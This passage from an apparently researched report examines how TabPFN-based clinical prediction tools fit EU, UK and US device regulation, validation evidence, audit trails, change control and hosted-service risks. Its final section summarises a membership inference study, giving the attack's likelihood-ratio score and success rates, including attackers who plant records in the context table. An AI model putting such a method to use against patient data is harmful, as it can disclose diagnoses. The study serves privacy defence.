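or about 1% of the threshold. Later versions are larger and will have needed more computation, but they still output probabilities and numbers, so they also fail the test on what a model can generate. The Commission gives comparable examples of models that used enough computation but do not qualify because their abilities are too narrow, such as one that only transcribes speech.

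Predicting any column of any table is better seen as one task applied to many subjects than as a wide range of tasks, although the guidelines are not binding and someone could argue otherwise. On that view, Prior Labs does not have to produce the documentation that the Act requires of a company such as OpenAI, even though Prior Labs' model may be part of a device that influences decisions about ventilators.

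The manufacturer still needs much of the same information to satisfy a notified body. The AI Act partly provides for this by requiring anyone who supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the manufacturer on the information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers who release a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The downloadable TabPFN-3 does not have such a licence, so the exemption does not cover it. In its commercial agreement with the supplier, a manufacturer can ask for an account of the prior, the exact version of the weights, and notice of changes. The requirement for a written agreement is one of the high-risk duties, which do not apply until August 2028, so until then the manufacturer can rely only on its bargaining power to get this information.

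### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under rules from 2002, which follow older EU directives. Under these rules, a manufacturer can place much decision-support software in class I and declare compliance itself, whereas current EU law would require a notified body. Great Britain also accepts devices with European certification for the time being, and Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Great Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. The rules for new devices are changing. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is consulting on the costs and benefits of draft regulations for 2026, which would speed up access partly by relying on earlier authorisations from regulators abroad, including Australia's. With a TabPFN tool, the foreign regulator may not have assessed the same context table that British hospitals would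 use, a problem that hardly arises with a scanner or a pacemaker.

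## What validation evidence regulators expect and what studies provide

Once a tool counts as a medical device, its manufacturer has to show that it works for the patients and purpose on its label. The FDA calls this validation, by which it means confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use. Many developers also use the term for tuning a model during development, but the FDA has asked manufacturers to avoid that use in their applications, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

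### Six stages of evidence

Evidence about a prediction tool can come from six kinds of study, which get steadily closer to ordinary care.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The developer holds back some patients from the development hospitals | Whether the model predicts well for very similar patients |
| Later patients | The finished model predicts for patients whom the same hospitals admit afterwards | Whether it still works as time passes |
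| External validation | The finished model predicts for patients from institutions that supplied no development data | Whether it works elsewhere |
| Silent trial | The tool runs on current patients, but those treating them do not see its output | Whether it works on live data |
| Use under supervision | Clinicians see the predictions, with extra checks and a plan for stopping | How people use it and what goes wrong |
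| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients, doctors or wards get the tool | Whether patients do better |

An internal test is the weakest of these, because it can't reveal a fault in how the development hospitals record their data. Testing on later patients also checks whether the model copes with changes over time, such as a new laboratory analyser, and external validation checks whether it copes with differences between hospitals. For both, the developer must first finish the model, which with TabPFN means freezing the weights, the context table, the preprocessing and the threshold. If the developer moves some of the new hospital's patients into the context table and tests on the rest, the result applies only to that hospital, and every other hospital would need its own test.

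A silent trial can expose problems that don't show up in records of past patients. Those records already contain the urea result, but on the ward it may arrive an hour after the tool should have made its prediction. A silent trial is also the last chance to check calibration before the predictions start to affect outcomes. Suppose the pneumonia tool correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of needing intensive care. If doctors see the predictions and treat these patients early, they might keep half of the expected 40 out of intensive care. The predictions would then appear twice as high as they should have been, even though they were correct.

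Supervised use shows what clinicians do with the predictions, but without a comparison group it can't show a benefit, since a fall in deaths might come from a mild winter. A randomised trial can show a benefit, but it needs about 2,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%. It needs more if it randomises whole wards rather than individual patients.

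### Why artificial tables do not count as validation

Validation tests whether the patterns in one context table hold for the next patients at a particular hospital. TabPFN v2's pretraining on 130 million artificial tables is not a substitute for this. Pretraining and general benchmarks show that the network is good at finding patterns in tables, but no artificial table reflects that hospital's laboratory, test-ordering habits or way of deciding who "needed" intensive care.

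Suppose the respiratory rates in the context table come from monitors, while nurses at another hospital estimate the rate by eye and mostly write down 18. TabPFN may capture the relation between rate and risk in the context table perfectly and still give the wrong risks at the second hospital. A better pretrained network would not fix this, because it would only reproduce the context table's pattern more accurately.

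An advantage of pretraining only on artificial data is that the network cannot have memorised the test patients, which is a known problem with models trained on public data. Real-TabPFN-2.5's training included real tables, so a manufacturer that uses it should check that its validation data are not among them.

### What the FDA asks for

The most detailed American statement is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for a device that uses AI. It was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ahead. An earlier FDA agenda had given it lower priority. Like the FDA's guidance on decision support, the final version will not bind manufacturers.

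The draft recommends that test data generally come from sites not used in development, and that developers have no access to the data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Foreign test data need a justification, because AI devices may be unusually sensitive to local patterns. A tool like NIVPredict, whose context table comes from Brazil, would therefore need mostly American patients in its test data, though not necessarily in its context table.

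The manufacturer should write down the analysis and the criteria for success before the test begins, and should not adjust the model after seeing the results. The main analysis must also account for chance. Suppose the goal is a sensitivity of at least 80%, and the tool catches 45 of 50 cases, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the tool narrowly fails because the lower end is below 80%.

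For prognostic tools, the FDA mentions studies that follow patients over time and check calibration as well as ranking. It wants results by sex, age, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment. If the software rejects cases for poor quality, the manufacturer should report how many and recalculate the results counting them all as errors. The same calculation would suit a TabPFN tool that gives no prediction for unusual patients. Depending on the intended use, the manufacturer may also have to test clinicians working with the device. It should test any display of explanations too, because a badly designed display could significantly mislead clinicians.

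Some of the recommendations are harder to meet with TabPFN. A competent practitioner should be able to build an equivalent model from the model's description, which is impossible without the context table or a very similar one. For a pretrained model, the manufacturer should specify the pretraining data and how it obtained the model. If an application relies on synthetic data, the manufacturer should explain how the data were generated and why they suit the purpose. The agency has in mind data that imitate real patients, such as those SMOTE produces, and TabPFN's artificial tables are not imitations of this kind. Either way, the manufacturer would need the model's supplier to describe the prior.

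In a separate consultation, the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the paper drew hundreds of comments. According to *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (PYMNTS, 2026), one option is for manufacturers to run benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safety first, then confirm that the device works with actual patients, though not always in a prospective trial. The paper covers foundation models, but it is less relevant to TabPFN tools than that suggests, because it responds to systems that accept open-ended instructions and vary their answers. A TabPFN tool takes fixed columns and returns a probability, so ordinary validation fits it well enough.

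It is less clear how to regulate tools that hospitals build for themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, separate from the rules for commercial devices.

### European clinical evaluation and the research checklists

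EU device law requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses clinical data on its device and keeps doing so after sale. For software, guidance from the EU's device authorities divides this into three parts:

- **Clinical association.** The output must have an accepted link to the condition. For the pneumonia tool, published research on respiratory rate, urea and deterioration could support it.
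- **Technical performance.** The software must compute its output correctly and reliably. The manufacturer could show that the same record always produces the same risk and that a blank field has the intended effect.
- **Clinical performance.** The output must be useful for the intended patients. This is where accuracy and calibration in independent patients belong.

The law does not require a randomised trial for every tool. Manufacturers of class III devices generally have to run a clinical investigation (a study of the device in people). A notified body may certify a class IIa or IIb tool using data from existing records if it finds the data sufficient.

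Research methodologists have also produced two checklists that help in judging a published study, though neither is law. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps a reader judge whether the results are likely to be biased, with 16 questions on how researchers developed the model and 18 on how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A paper can satisfy TRIPOD+AI and still do badly on PROBAST+AI, for example if it fully reports that the researchers used the test patients' data to choose their model.

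Under one TRIPOD+AI item, a paper should describe the full model in enough detail for others to make predictions for new patients, or at least report any restrictions on access. This is awkward for TabPFN because, while a regression paper can print its coefficients, a TabPFN paper would have to share the confidential context table or offer predictions through a website.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known American failure of this kind involved a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a leading supplier of hospital record systems, offered the model to its customers, and hundreds of hospitals used it. It was a form of logistic regression, not a neural network, but Epic kept its details private.

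In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model based on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the threshold they tested, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

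Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to retrain it on their own patients before using it. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the original model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A TabPFN context table can easily have the same fault, because past records include tests that doctors ordered once they were already worried.

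### The Sepsis ImmunoScore as a precedent

On 2 April 2024, the FDA authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the American company Prenosis, about eleven months after receiving the application. The tool is a useful precedent for TabPFN because it works on tabular data. It takes up to 22 values, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and assigns a patient with suspected infection to one of four groups by the risk of sepsis within 24 hours.

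Prenosis has published results from 3,457 patients. The AUROC was 0.85 in the development group, 0.80 in further patients from the same hospitals and 0.81 in 698 patients from other hospitals. In that last group, no patients in the lowest risk category died in hospital, compared with 18% in the highest. These results are good evidence that the score ranks patients properly at hospitals it was not built on. The company had no randomised trial showing that patients do better when their doctors see the score.

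The authorisation used the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. It created the category "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis" and placed it in class II, the middle of the three American risk classes. FDA's *Product Classification* limits the category to software that supports a clinician's judgement. The software must not be the sole determining factor in assessing whether a patient has sepsis, and it is not for monitoring response to treatment.

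Class II devices of a new type are subject to special controls, which every later device in the category must also meet. For clinical software, these usually cover clinical testing, software testing and labelling. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a new type of device may also need a plan for monitoring its performance after sale, and the agency can then require one for similar devices.

A later manufacturer can use the shorter 510(k) route by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA Product Code SAK*, a page in a database of clearances, lists a second company, Bayesian Health, in the sepsis category. A manufacturer could try the 510(k) route with a sepsis tool built on TabPFN if the tool raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA has not said publicly whether dependence on a context table would raise such a question.

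No authorised device built on a tabular foundation model was publicly known in early December 2026. The nearest precedents are imaging devices. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared chest X-ray software from DeepHealth, which the company describes as one of the first cleared products of its kind derived from a foundation model. An authorised tabular device could have gone unnoticed, since public summaries often describe a model only as "machine learning".

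### Outcome studies among 1,357 authorised devices

Regulators normally authorise medical AI devices without evidence that patients do better. Lunde (2026) reviewed the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of them. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Only three had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the cost and difficulty of running trials at several centres, and a system that lets manufacturers rely on similarity to earlier devices.

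The FDA still reviews some evidence of performance for each of the other 1,354 devices, and the search would miss unregistered studies and those that don't name the device. Many of the devices do something narrow, such as measuring an organ on a scan, for which a mortality trial would make little sense. The gap matters more for a prognostic tool, because a correct risk estimate of 22% helps the woman with pneumonia only if it leads her doctor to make a better decision than he would have made without it.

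### The asthma study

TabPFN studies mostly stop at an earlier stage. One of the more careful ones is *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In cough variant asthma, a cough is the only or main symptom, and diagnosis takes lung function tests that many clinics can't offer. The researchers tried to predict the condition from 54 blood measurements instead. They built the model on data from 428 patients at one hospital of Wuhan University in China and compared it with XGBoost.

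| Patients | Number | TabPFN AUROC (95% interval) | XGBoost AUROC | TabPFN sensitivity | TabPFN specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 428 | 0.995 (0.991–0.998) | 0.999 | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| Internal test | 105 | 0.964 (0.931–0.992) | 0.890 | 88.0% | 90.9% |
| Later, same hospital | 59 | 0.925 (0.839–0.979) | 0.846 | 77.8% | 87.5% |
| Another hospital | 78 | 0.858 (0.763–0.943) | 0.912 | 71.4% | 86.0% |

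The training figure is not evidence of accuracy, because the diagnoses TabPFN was predicting for those 428 patients were already in its context table.

As expected, the other three figures fall as the patients become less like those in the table. The groups are small, so the fall from 0.925 to 0.858 could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 0.964 to 0.858 is slightly more than chance would readily explain. XGBoost did worse than TabPFN at the first hospital and better at the second, so a manufacturer that stopped after the internal test might have been too sure of its choice of model. That reversal may also be due to chance, and the comparison was uneven because the researchers filled in missing values for XGBoost but left them blank for TabPFN.

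The calibration is more doubtful than the ranking. Yang and colleagues corrected TabPFN's probabilities with a curve fitted only to the training patients. If those patients were already in the context table when TabPFN made predictions for them, the curve was fitted to almost perfect predictions and may not suit the less accurate ones for new patients. They report generally good agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, but they judged this from graphs, and the groups were small.

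Even if the internal results held everywhere, the meaning of a positive result would depend on how common the disease is. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the internal sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 91%, the numbers for 1,000 patients are:

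| | 40% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 352 | 44 |
| Patients without it | 600 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 54 | about 86 |
| Positive predictive value | 87% | 34% |

A prevalence of 40% is plausible in a chronic cough clinic, where Yang and colleagues cite figures of 25% to 42%. Prevalence might be around 5% if family doctors used the tool on everyone with a cough. With the sensitivity and specificity from the second hospital, the positive predictive value would be about 77% in the clinic and 21% in family practice.

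The researchers want family doctors to use the tool, but the evidence is weakest for that setting. Every patient in the study had completed lung function tests, and those without asthma had a definite alternative diagnosis, so the study left out the unclear cases that family doctors often see. Five of the 54 columns are clotting tests that primary care doesn't routinely order. Without them, the tool's specificity at the second hospital was only 55.8% and its sensitivity was 88.6%. If 5% of patients had asthma, about one in ten of those flagged would have it.

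Yang and colleagues kept the later and external patients out of development, and they published a comparison that TabPFN lost. But the second hospital belongs to the same university as the first, and only 35 of its patients had the disease. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Under the FDA's draft, the study would be a promising start but would need several more sites.

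### When "external" patients are not external

Some TabPFN papers use "external" more loosely. Adeoye and Su (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for predicting post-excision recurrence and malignant progression*, studied patients after surgery to remove mouth patches that can turn into cancer. They developed their models on 312 patients from two Hong Kong hospitals. The 54 "external" patients came from one of the same hospitals in later years, so the models were tested on later patients but not at a new hospital. TabPFN's AUROC for predicting cancer was 0.912, but only seven of the 54 developed it.

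Adeoye and Su also used those 54 patients to choose TabPFN as the final model from four candidates. Choosing on a small test group favours models that do well on it by chance, and the recurrence results suggest that chance played a part. In repeated internal tests on the 312 development patients, TabPFN had a median AUROC of 0.551, hardly better than chance, while another network, TabNet, reached 0.708. On the later patients, eight of whom had a recurrence, TabPFN had the highest AUROC, at 0.791. The later group also had a median follow-up of about three years, compared with nine in the development group, so some cancers in the later group may not have appeared yet.

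The kidney injury study by Xu and colleagues used data from patients in another country, but the fall in AUROC for those patients reflects both the change of hospital and the loss of some columns.

### The NHS ventilation pilot

The British pilot of the ventilation tool goes a stage further because it is a silent trial. Clinicians enter a patient's data when breathing support through a mask begins and again two hours later. Researchers run the prediction and compare it with the patient's outcome. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN's predictions were correct for 22 of 24 patients (92%).

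With 24 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's accuracy runs from roughly 74% to 98%. How good that accuracy is depends on how often mask ventilation fails, which Prior Labs puts at up to 40%. At that rate, predicting success for every patient would be right 60% of the time, and the tool is clearly better. If ventilation fails in only 20% of patients at this hospital, the same prediction would be right 80% of the time, which is within the interval. Prior Labs doesn't report how many of the 24 patients had failed ventilation or which two predictions were wrong. If ventilation failed in five patients and the tool missed two of them, it identified only three of the five who most needed a warning.

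Hiding the predictions from the doctors made the comparison fair, because the predictions could not influence them. It also means the pilot can't show whether doctors would act sooner with the tool, or whether more patients would survive. The outcome is partly a doctor's decision, since mask ventilation often "fails" when a doctor decides to put the patient on a ventilator. A tool that predicts this outcome well may partly be predicting local practice, which could differ at another hospital.

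When Prior Labs described the pilot, the researchers planned to follow it with a randomised trial at several NHS centres. To settle the question, the trial would have to measure outcomes such as survival or days on a ventilator, not just accuracy.

### Whether opacity should raise the requirement

The FDA's draft guidance gives a good reason to require more validation evidence for opaque models. The agency considers AI devices particularly prone to unexpected differences between groups of patients, because they rely on learned relationships that users can't easily see. If a regression assigns lower risk to patients with higher creatinine, a kidney specialist can object before anyone tries it on a patient. Testing would reveal the same fault in TabPFN only if the test included enough patients with high creatinine. A manufacturer that can't offer inspection as evidence should have to provide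 other evidence in its place.

Epic's sepsis model was a regression, and it still performed badly at Michigan. Publishing its coefficients might have exposed some of its problems sooner, but nobody could have learned from them how common sepsis was at the next hospital or when doctors there ordered blood cultures. If regulators required a randomised trial for TabPFN but accepted an internal test for a regression, the same failure could happen again. They would also still have to decide how to treat boosted trees.

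The number of stages a tool must pass should probably depend on how much harm it could do, and the thoroughness of each stage on how opaque the model is. A tool that estimates one-year mortality for planning follow-up could reasonably go on sale after external validation at several hospitals, whatever model it uses. The pneumonia tool affects who gets intensive care, so it should also have a silent trial, followed by a comparison of doctors working with and without it.

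If the model is opaque, the manufacturer should add tests for what a reader could have checked by inspecting coefficients. These tests need computing time but no new patients. The manufacturer could use the records of several hundred real patients, vary each input across its plausible range, and look for predicted risks that change in the wrong direction. It could also resample the context table and shuffle the columns to see how much the predictions change.

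Testing subgroups is more expensive because it requires patients. A specialist could at least read a regression to see what it assumes about a small group, such as the few dialysis patients in the pneumonia table. TabPFN's assumptions can't be read this way, so the manufacturer has a stronger reason to exclude such a group from the intended use until it can test the tool on them.

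## Reconstructing a past prediction and controlling changes

A manufacturer can rely on its validation results later only if it knows which predictor a hospital was using on a given day and controls how that predictor changes.

A tool is auditable if someone can reproduce a past prediction from stored records and examine the circumstances in which the tool made it. An auditable tool need not be interpretable. An engineer with the right files can reproduce TabPFN's prediction of 22% for the woman with pneumonia without knowing why the model produced it. A risk score printed on a card is interpretable, but a past score can't be audited if nobody kept the values the doctor entered, because nobody can recalculate it.

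### What the audit trail has to contain

To reproduce one TabPFN output, the manufacturer and the hospital need to keep all of the following.

| Item | Detail that is easy to miss |
|---|---|
| Network weights | The file itself, not just the version's name |
| Context table | Every row and label as it stood that day, in the same order |
| Preprocessing | The manufacturer's code and the supplier's settings |
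| Ensemble settings and random seed | The number of passes that the software really ran |
| Software and hardware | Versions of all packages, type of processor, numerical precision |
| Patient's inputs | The values at the time of prediction, including blanks |
| Correction curve and threshold | The versions in force that day |
| Output and screen | The unrounded risk, the wording, and any warning or chart |

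A table of 800 patients and 12 columns takes little storage, so the manufacturer can save each version once and log that version's checksum with every prediction. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

The weights file needs a checksum too. According to *TabPFN*, the package's download page on PyPI, the software infers the model version from the file's name and assumes TabPFN-2 if the name doesn't include a version. Renaming the file when archiving it could therefore make it load incorrectly or not at all. The tidymodels R interface to TabPFN now stores the model version with each fitted model, but records "unknown" if the software can't determine it.

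Settings can differ from what the developer chose. Prior Labs sets TabPFN-3 to average eight passes by default. According to the release notes for another R package, mlr-org's *mlr3automl (development version)*, TabPFN-3 automatically raises this number when the table has more columns than one pass uses, even if the user has set a different value. The same notes record a change in the package's default temperature, which divides the log-odds of each prediction, from 1.0 to 0.9. That change alone would lower a predicted risk of 27% to 25%.

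Software updates can also change predictions while the weights stay the same. Prior Labs' *PriorLabs/TabPFN v7.0.0* changes the random seeds used in preprocessing, which may slightly alter results. A later minor release, Prior Labs' *PriorLabs/TabPFN v8.0.4*, stores the processed context of TabPFN-3 at lower numerical precision to save memory. Even splitting a batch of patients differently can change the last decimals, because computers round at each step. In practice, reproducing a prediction therefore means matching it within a small tolerance, such as 0.1 percentage points. A patient whose predicted risk is almost exactly at a 20% threshold might be flagged in one run and not in the next, so the audit trail must keep the original output as well as the means to recompute it.

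Tingle, Kourounis and colleagues (2026), in *Combining BulkFormer and TabPFN to predict post-transplant function from kidney biopsies*, come close to this standard. They name the exact TabPFN-2.5 weights file and the day they downloaded it, state which kidneys served as context for each prediction, and publish their code and data. They could publish the data because it came from earlier studies. A manufacturer with confidential records would have to store the equivalent files securely instead of publishing them.

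### An investigation a year later

Suppose the pneumonia tool runs on TabPFN-3 and shows "16%, low risk" for a 59-year-old man. The following night he goes to intensive care, where he dies. A year later, an investigator asks why the tool scored him so low.

A technician first enters the patient's values from the hospital record into the current tool and gets 35%. The manufacturer has refreshed the context table and moved to TabPFN-3.5 since the original prediction, so this result comes from a different predictor and does not show that the tool malfunctioned.

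The technician then restores the archived weights, table, software and settings. With the same values, the archived predictor gives 31%, which still doesn't match the screen. The log shows that his respiratory rate was blank when the tool ran at 14:10, and that a nurse entered a rate of 34 at 14:40. With the rate left blank, the archived predictor returns 16.0%, as it did on the day.

The investigator found that the tool ran half an hour too early and would have flagged the patient if it had had his respiratory rate. The stored image of the screen shows that nothing warned the doctor about the missing value. The hospital can fix the timing and the manufacturer can fix the screen, even though nobody has looked inside the network.

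She still doesn't know why a blank respiratory rate lowered the predicted risk so much. In August 2026 Prior Labs released a tool that shows which context rows most influence a prediction, and recommended it for investigating unexpected outputs. It might show that the most heavily weighted patients also had no recorded rate and did well, perhaps because nurses measure the sickest patients first. That pattern would support a reasonable guess at the cause but wouldn't prove it.

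If the hospital had kept only its current record, which shows a rate of 34, the replay would have stopped at 31%, and she could not have told whether the tool, the table or the record was at fault.

### When the table changes but the weights do not

Adding or deleting a record in TabPFN's context table changes the predictor at once, whereas an older model stays the same until someone refits it. Version 3 makes the effect of a deletion easy to estimate, because its output is a weighted share of context patients. Suppose the woman's uncorrected risk is 27%, and one earlier patient who needed intensive care carries 5% of the weight. If the manufacturer deletes that patient and the other weights keep their proportions, the risk becomes

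(0.27 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.23

After the correction curve is applied, that might be about 19%, so the tool would no longer flag her. Most deletions would change her prediction far less, since the average record among 800 carries 0.125% of the weight.

Changing the set of 800 patients is like refitting a regression on new patients, which clearly produces a new model. Either change can give the same patient a different risk, and the earlier validation no longer describes the tool exactly. A manufacturer could argue that changing the patients is only a data update, because no code or weight has changed and software that checks for drug interactions gets new entries all the time without becoming a new device. If regulators accepted that argument, a manufacturer could replace all 800 patients without anyone reviewing the result.

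Not every corrected typing error needs a clinical study. The manufacturer can give each table a version number and match the testing to the measured effect of the change, for example by running 1,000 stored patient records with the old and new tables and counting how many predictions cross the 20% threshold. It should also release tables at fixed intervals, because a table that grew every night would create 365 unvalidated predictors a year.

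Reconstructing a prediction and controlling changes are harder when the context records are chosen separately for each patient. The retrieval methods that Pham and colleagues tested search a large registry for similar patients and use only those as context, so there is no single table to approve. The manufacturer can instead validate the combination of weights, registry and selection rule. The audit trail then has to include the identifiers of the chosen records, and the registry must stay frozen between releases. Otherwise, two identical patients could get different predicted risks on Monday and Tuesday because another patient was discharged in between and added to the registry.

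Random selection causes a milder version of the problem. Prior Labs requires users of its hosted service to subsample rows if an upload exceeds 200 million cells, so the prediction also depends on which rows the software selected.

### Change plans in the United States and Europe

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

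In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plan for changes with three parts. The description of modifications specifies what will change. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with limits the new version must meet. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The device must keep its intended use, and if an update fails its tests, the old version stays in place.

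EU device law has no explicit equivalent yet. The manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for changes to an assessed device that could affect safety or performance. The Commission's proposed reform would let the manufacturer and notified body agree on a change plan in advance. Once the AI Act applies, changes that the manufacturer planned at the first assessment will not need a new one. This exemption covers systems that "continue to learn" after sale, a phrase that poorly fits a model with frozen weights. But the Act also defines a substantial modification as a change not foreseen in the first assessment, so planned changes to a frozen model should not need a new assessment either.

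The entries below apply these rules to the pneumonia tool by analogy.

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed context table, same hospitals and columns | Well suited to a change plan | Approval if it could affect performance |
| New TabPFN version | New submission, unless the plan covers that specific change | Approval almost certainly needed |
| New hospital, same table | Usually no new submission if the patients fit the label | Usually no new approval if the patients fit the label |
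| New hospital, with its own table | Possible under a plan for local versions | Approval of the local version or of a method for making it |

Refreshing the table fits a change plan best, because the manufacturer can describe the change exactly in advance. For example, it might add last year's patients from the same three hospitals every January, using the same definition of "needing" intensive care. It could require that, among at least 1,000 recent patients who are not in the table, the AUROC falls by no more than 0.02, the calibration slope stays between 0.8 and 1.2, and sensitivity does not drop in any large age group. The rules for building the table would go under the FDA's heading on retraining, although the model is never retrained here.

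A new model version is a much poorer fit for such a plan, because the manufacturer would be asking the FDA to approve a network that its supplier has not yet built. Version 3 replaced the architecture of version 2.5, and no plan written in 2025 could have described that change specifically. A plan might reasonably cover a move to a named version that already exists, but the manufacturer could then include that version's test results in its application instead.

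When the tool is used at a new hospital, good practice requires a lot even if the law requires nothing. If only 5% of the patients there need intensive care, the unchanged tool will overestimate their risk, as explained above. Giving the hospital its own table could solve this, but each table is another predictor to test, log and monitor.

### TabPFN as third-party software

The international standard IEC 62304 sets out how manufacturers should develop and maintain medical software. The FDA recognises it, and European notified bodies generally expect manufacturers to follow it. TabPFN falls under the standard's category of "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which includes ready-made software not developed for a medical device.

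The standard allows such components but makes the manufacturer responsible for them. The manufacturer must identify each one by name, maker and exact version. If a failure could cause harm, the manufacturer must also state what the component has to do and what system it needs, and check the supplier's list of known faults for any that could endanger patients. Its maintenance plan must cover upgrades, fixes and the end of the supplier's support.

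For TabPFN, the manufacturer should list the package and the weights as two components, since Prior Labs updates and licenses them separately. The upgrade notes for version 3 show why the fault lists matter. Prior Labs reports fixing silent errors on Apple graphics processors and an overflow that could silently degrade numerical predictions. It also tells users to expect slightly different predictions, partly because it corrected the order of columns in one encoding step. The same release deprecated several add-ons, including one for survival analysis, so a manufacturer that relied on that add-on would have had to freeze the old version or rebuild part of its tool.

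IEC 62304 was written for conventional programs, in which a requirement corresponds to some piece of code. A manufacturer can require that the package return a probability between 0 and 1 and that the same input give the same output. But the manufacturer can't trace a requirement such as "risk must not fall as creatinine rises" to any part of the weights, so it has to test that by running the model and checking its outputs.

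### Models on the supplier's servers

A manufacturer can run TabPFN on its own computers, where the weights and software stay the same until it installs an update. If it uses the supplier's hosted service, the supplier controls both, and the manufacturer can't archive either. A manufacturer that wants a stronger variant, such as version 3-Plus, generally has to use the hosted service unless it buys an enterprise installation.

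Models change quickly. Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) lists releases in May, August, September and November. The May release changed the service's default random seed and introduced new addresses for sending requests, with the old ones available only "for a short period of time". Prior Labs announced these changes, but a tool that uses the default model could still start giving different risk estimates without anyone at the hospital noticing. A manufacturer should request a named version. Each night, it should also send the service a fixed set of invented patients and compare the results with the correct outputs it has stored, because any difference means the predictor has changed.

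The supplier can also withdraw a version. Prior Labs' *Old* (2025), the terms that applied until 26 March 2026, allowed it to modify or discontinue parts of the software as necessary. Prior Labs now states that earlier releases remain available under their original licences. This helps users who have downloaded the weights, but it is not a commitment to run those releases on the hosted service for ten years. The company's priorities may also change, since it agreed in May 2026 to be acquired by the software company SAP. Besides notice of changes, the manufacturer's contract should guarantee continued access to a fixed version and a way to reproduce old predictions if the service closes.

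Licences also affect the choice. The weights of versions 2.5 to 3.5 are free only for non-commercial use. A manufacturer needs a commercial licence even to compare models when deciding which to buy. It also needs one to train a commercial model on TabPFN's outputs, so it can't avoid the licence by distilling TabPFN into a small network. Version 2's licence has no such limits beyond attribution, so a manufacturer that puts independence first could accept the older model.

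The last problem is that using the hosted service means sending patient data to Prior Labs. A customer uploads the context table, receives an identifier for it, and then sends new patients' rows for prediction. Prior Labs' *Security* states that the company encrypts uploads, may store them temporarily, deletes them on request and never trains its models on them, but the terms in force until March 2026 gave it the right to use uploads for training.

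These safeguards may not matter for a hospital, because Prior Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) prohibits uploading personal data for processing. Records without names are still personal data if someone could reasonably identify a patient by combining dates, diagnoses and laboratory values. A European manufacturer should therefore run the model locally or in a private cloud it controls, unless its data are anonymous or it has negotiated other terms.

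### What predictions reveal about the context table

A model's predictions can reveal whose records are in its context table, even if the table never leaves the hospital. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the table includes it. If the table contains only HIV patients, confirming that the record is there would disclose the person's diagnosis.

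Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, tested such attacks on TabPFN with five general datasets. The attacker builds 128 practice tables from similar data, half of them with the person's record and half without, and notes how confidently the model predicts that person's known outcome each time. This gives two bell curves of confidence. The attacker then queries the real tool and checks which curve the answer fits better:

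score = log [ p(confidence | record in table) ÷ p(confidence | record not in table) ]

The weakest attacker saw only the predicted category and had to measure how stable it was when the record changed slightly. The strongest attacker saw probabilities and could also plant false records in the table, as a hospital contributing to a shared registry might.

| What the attacker can do | AUROC of the attack | Members identified, at 1% false alarms |
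|---|---|---|
| See categories only | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| See probabilities | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| See categories and add records | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| See probabilities and add records | 0.96 | 75.4% |

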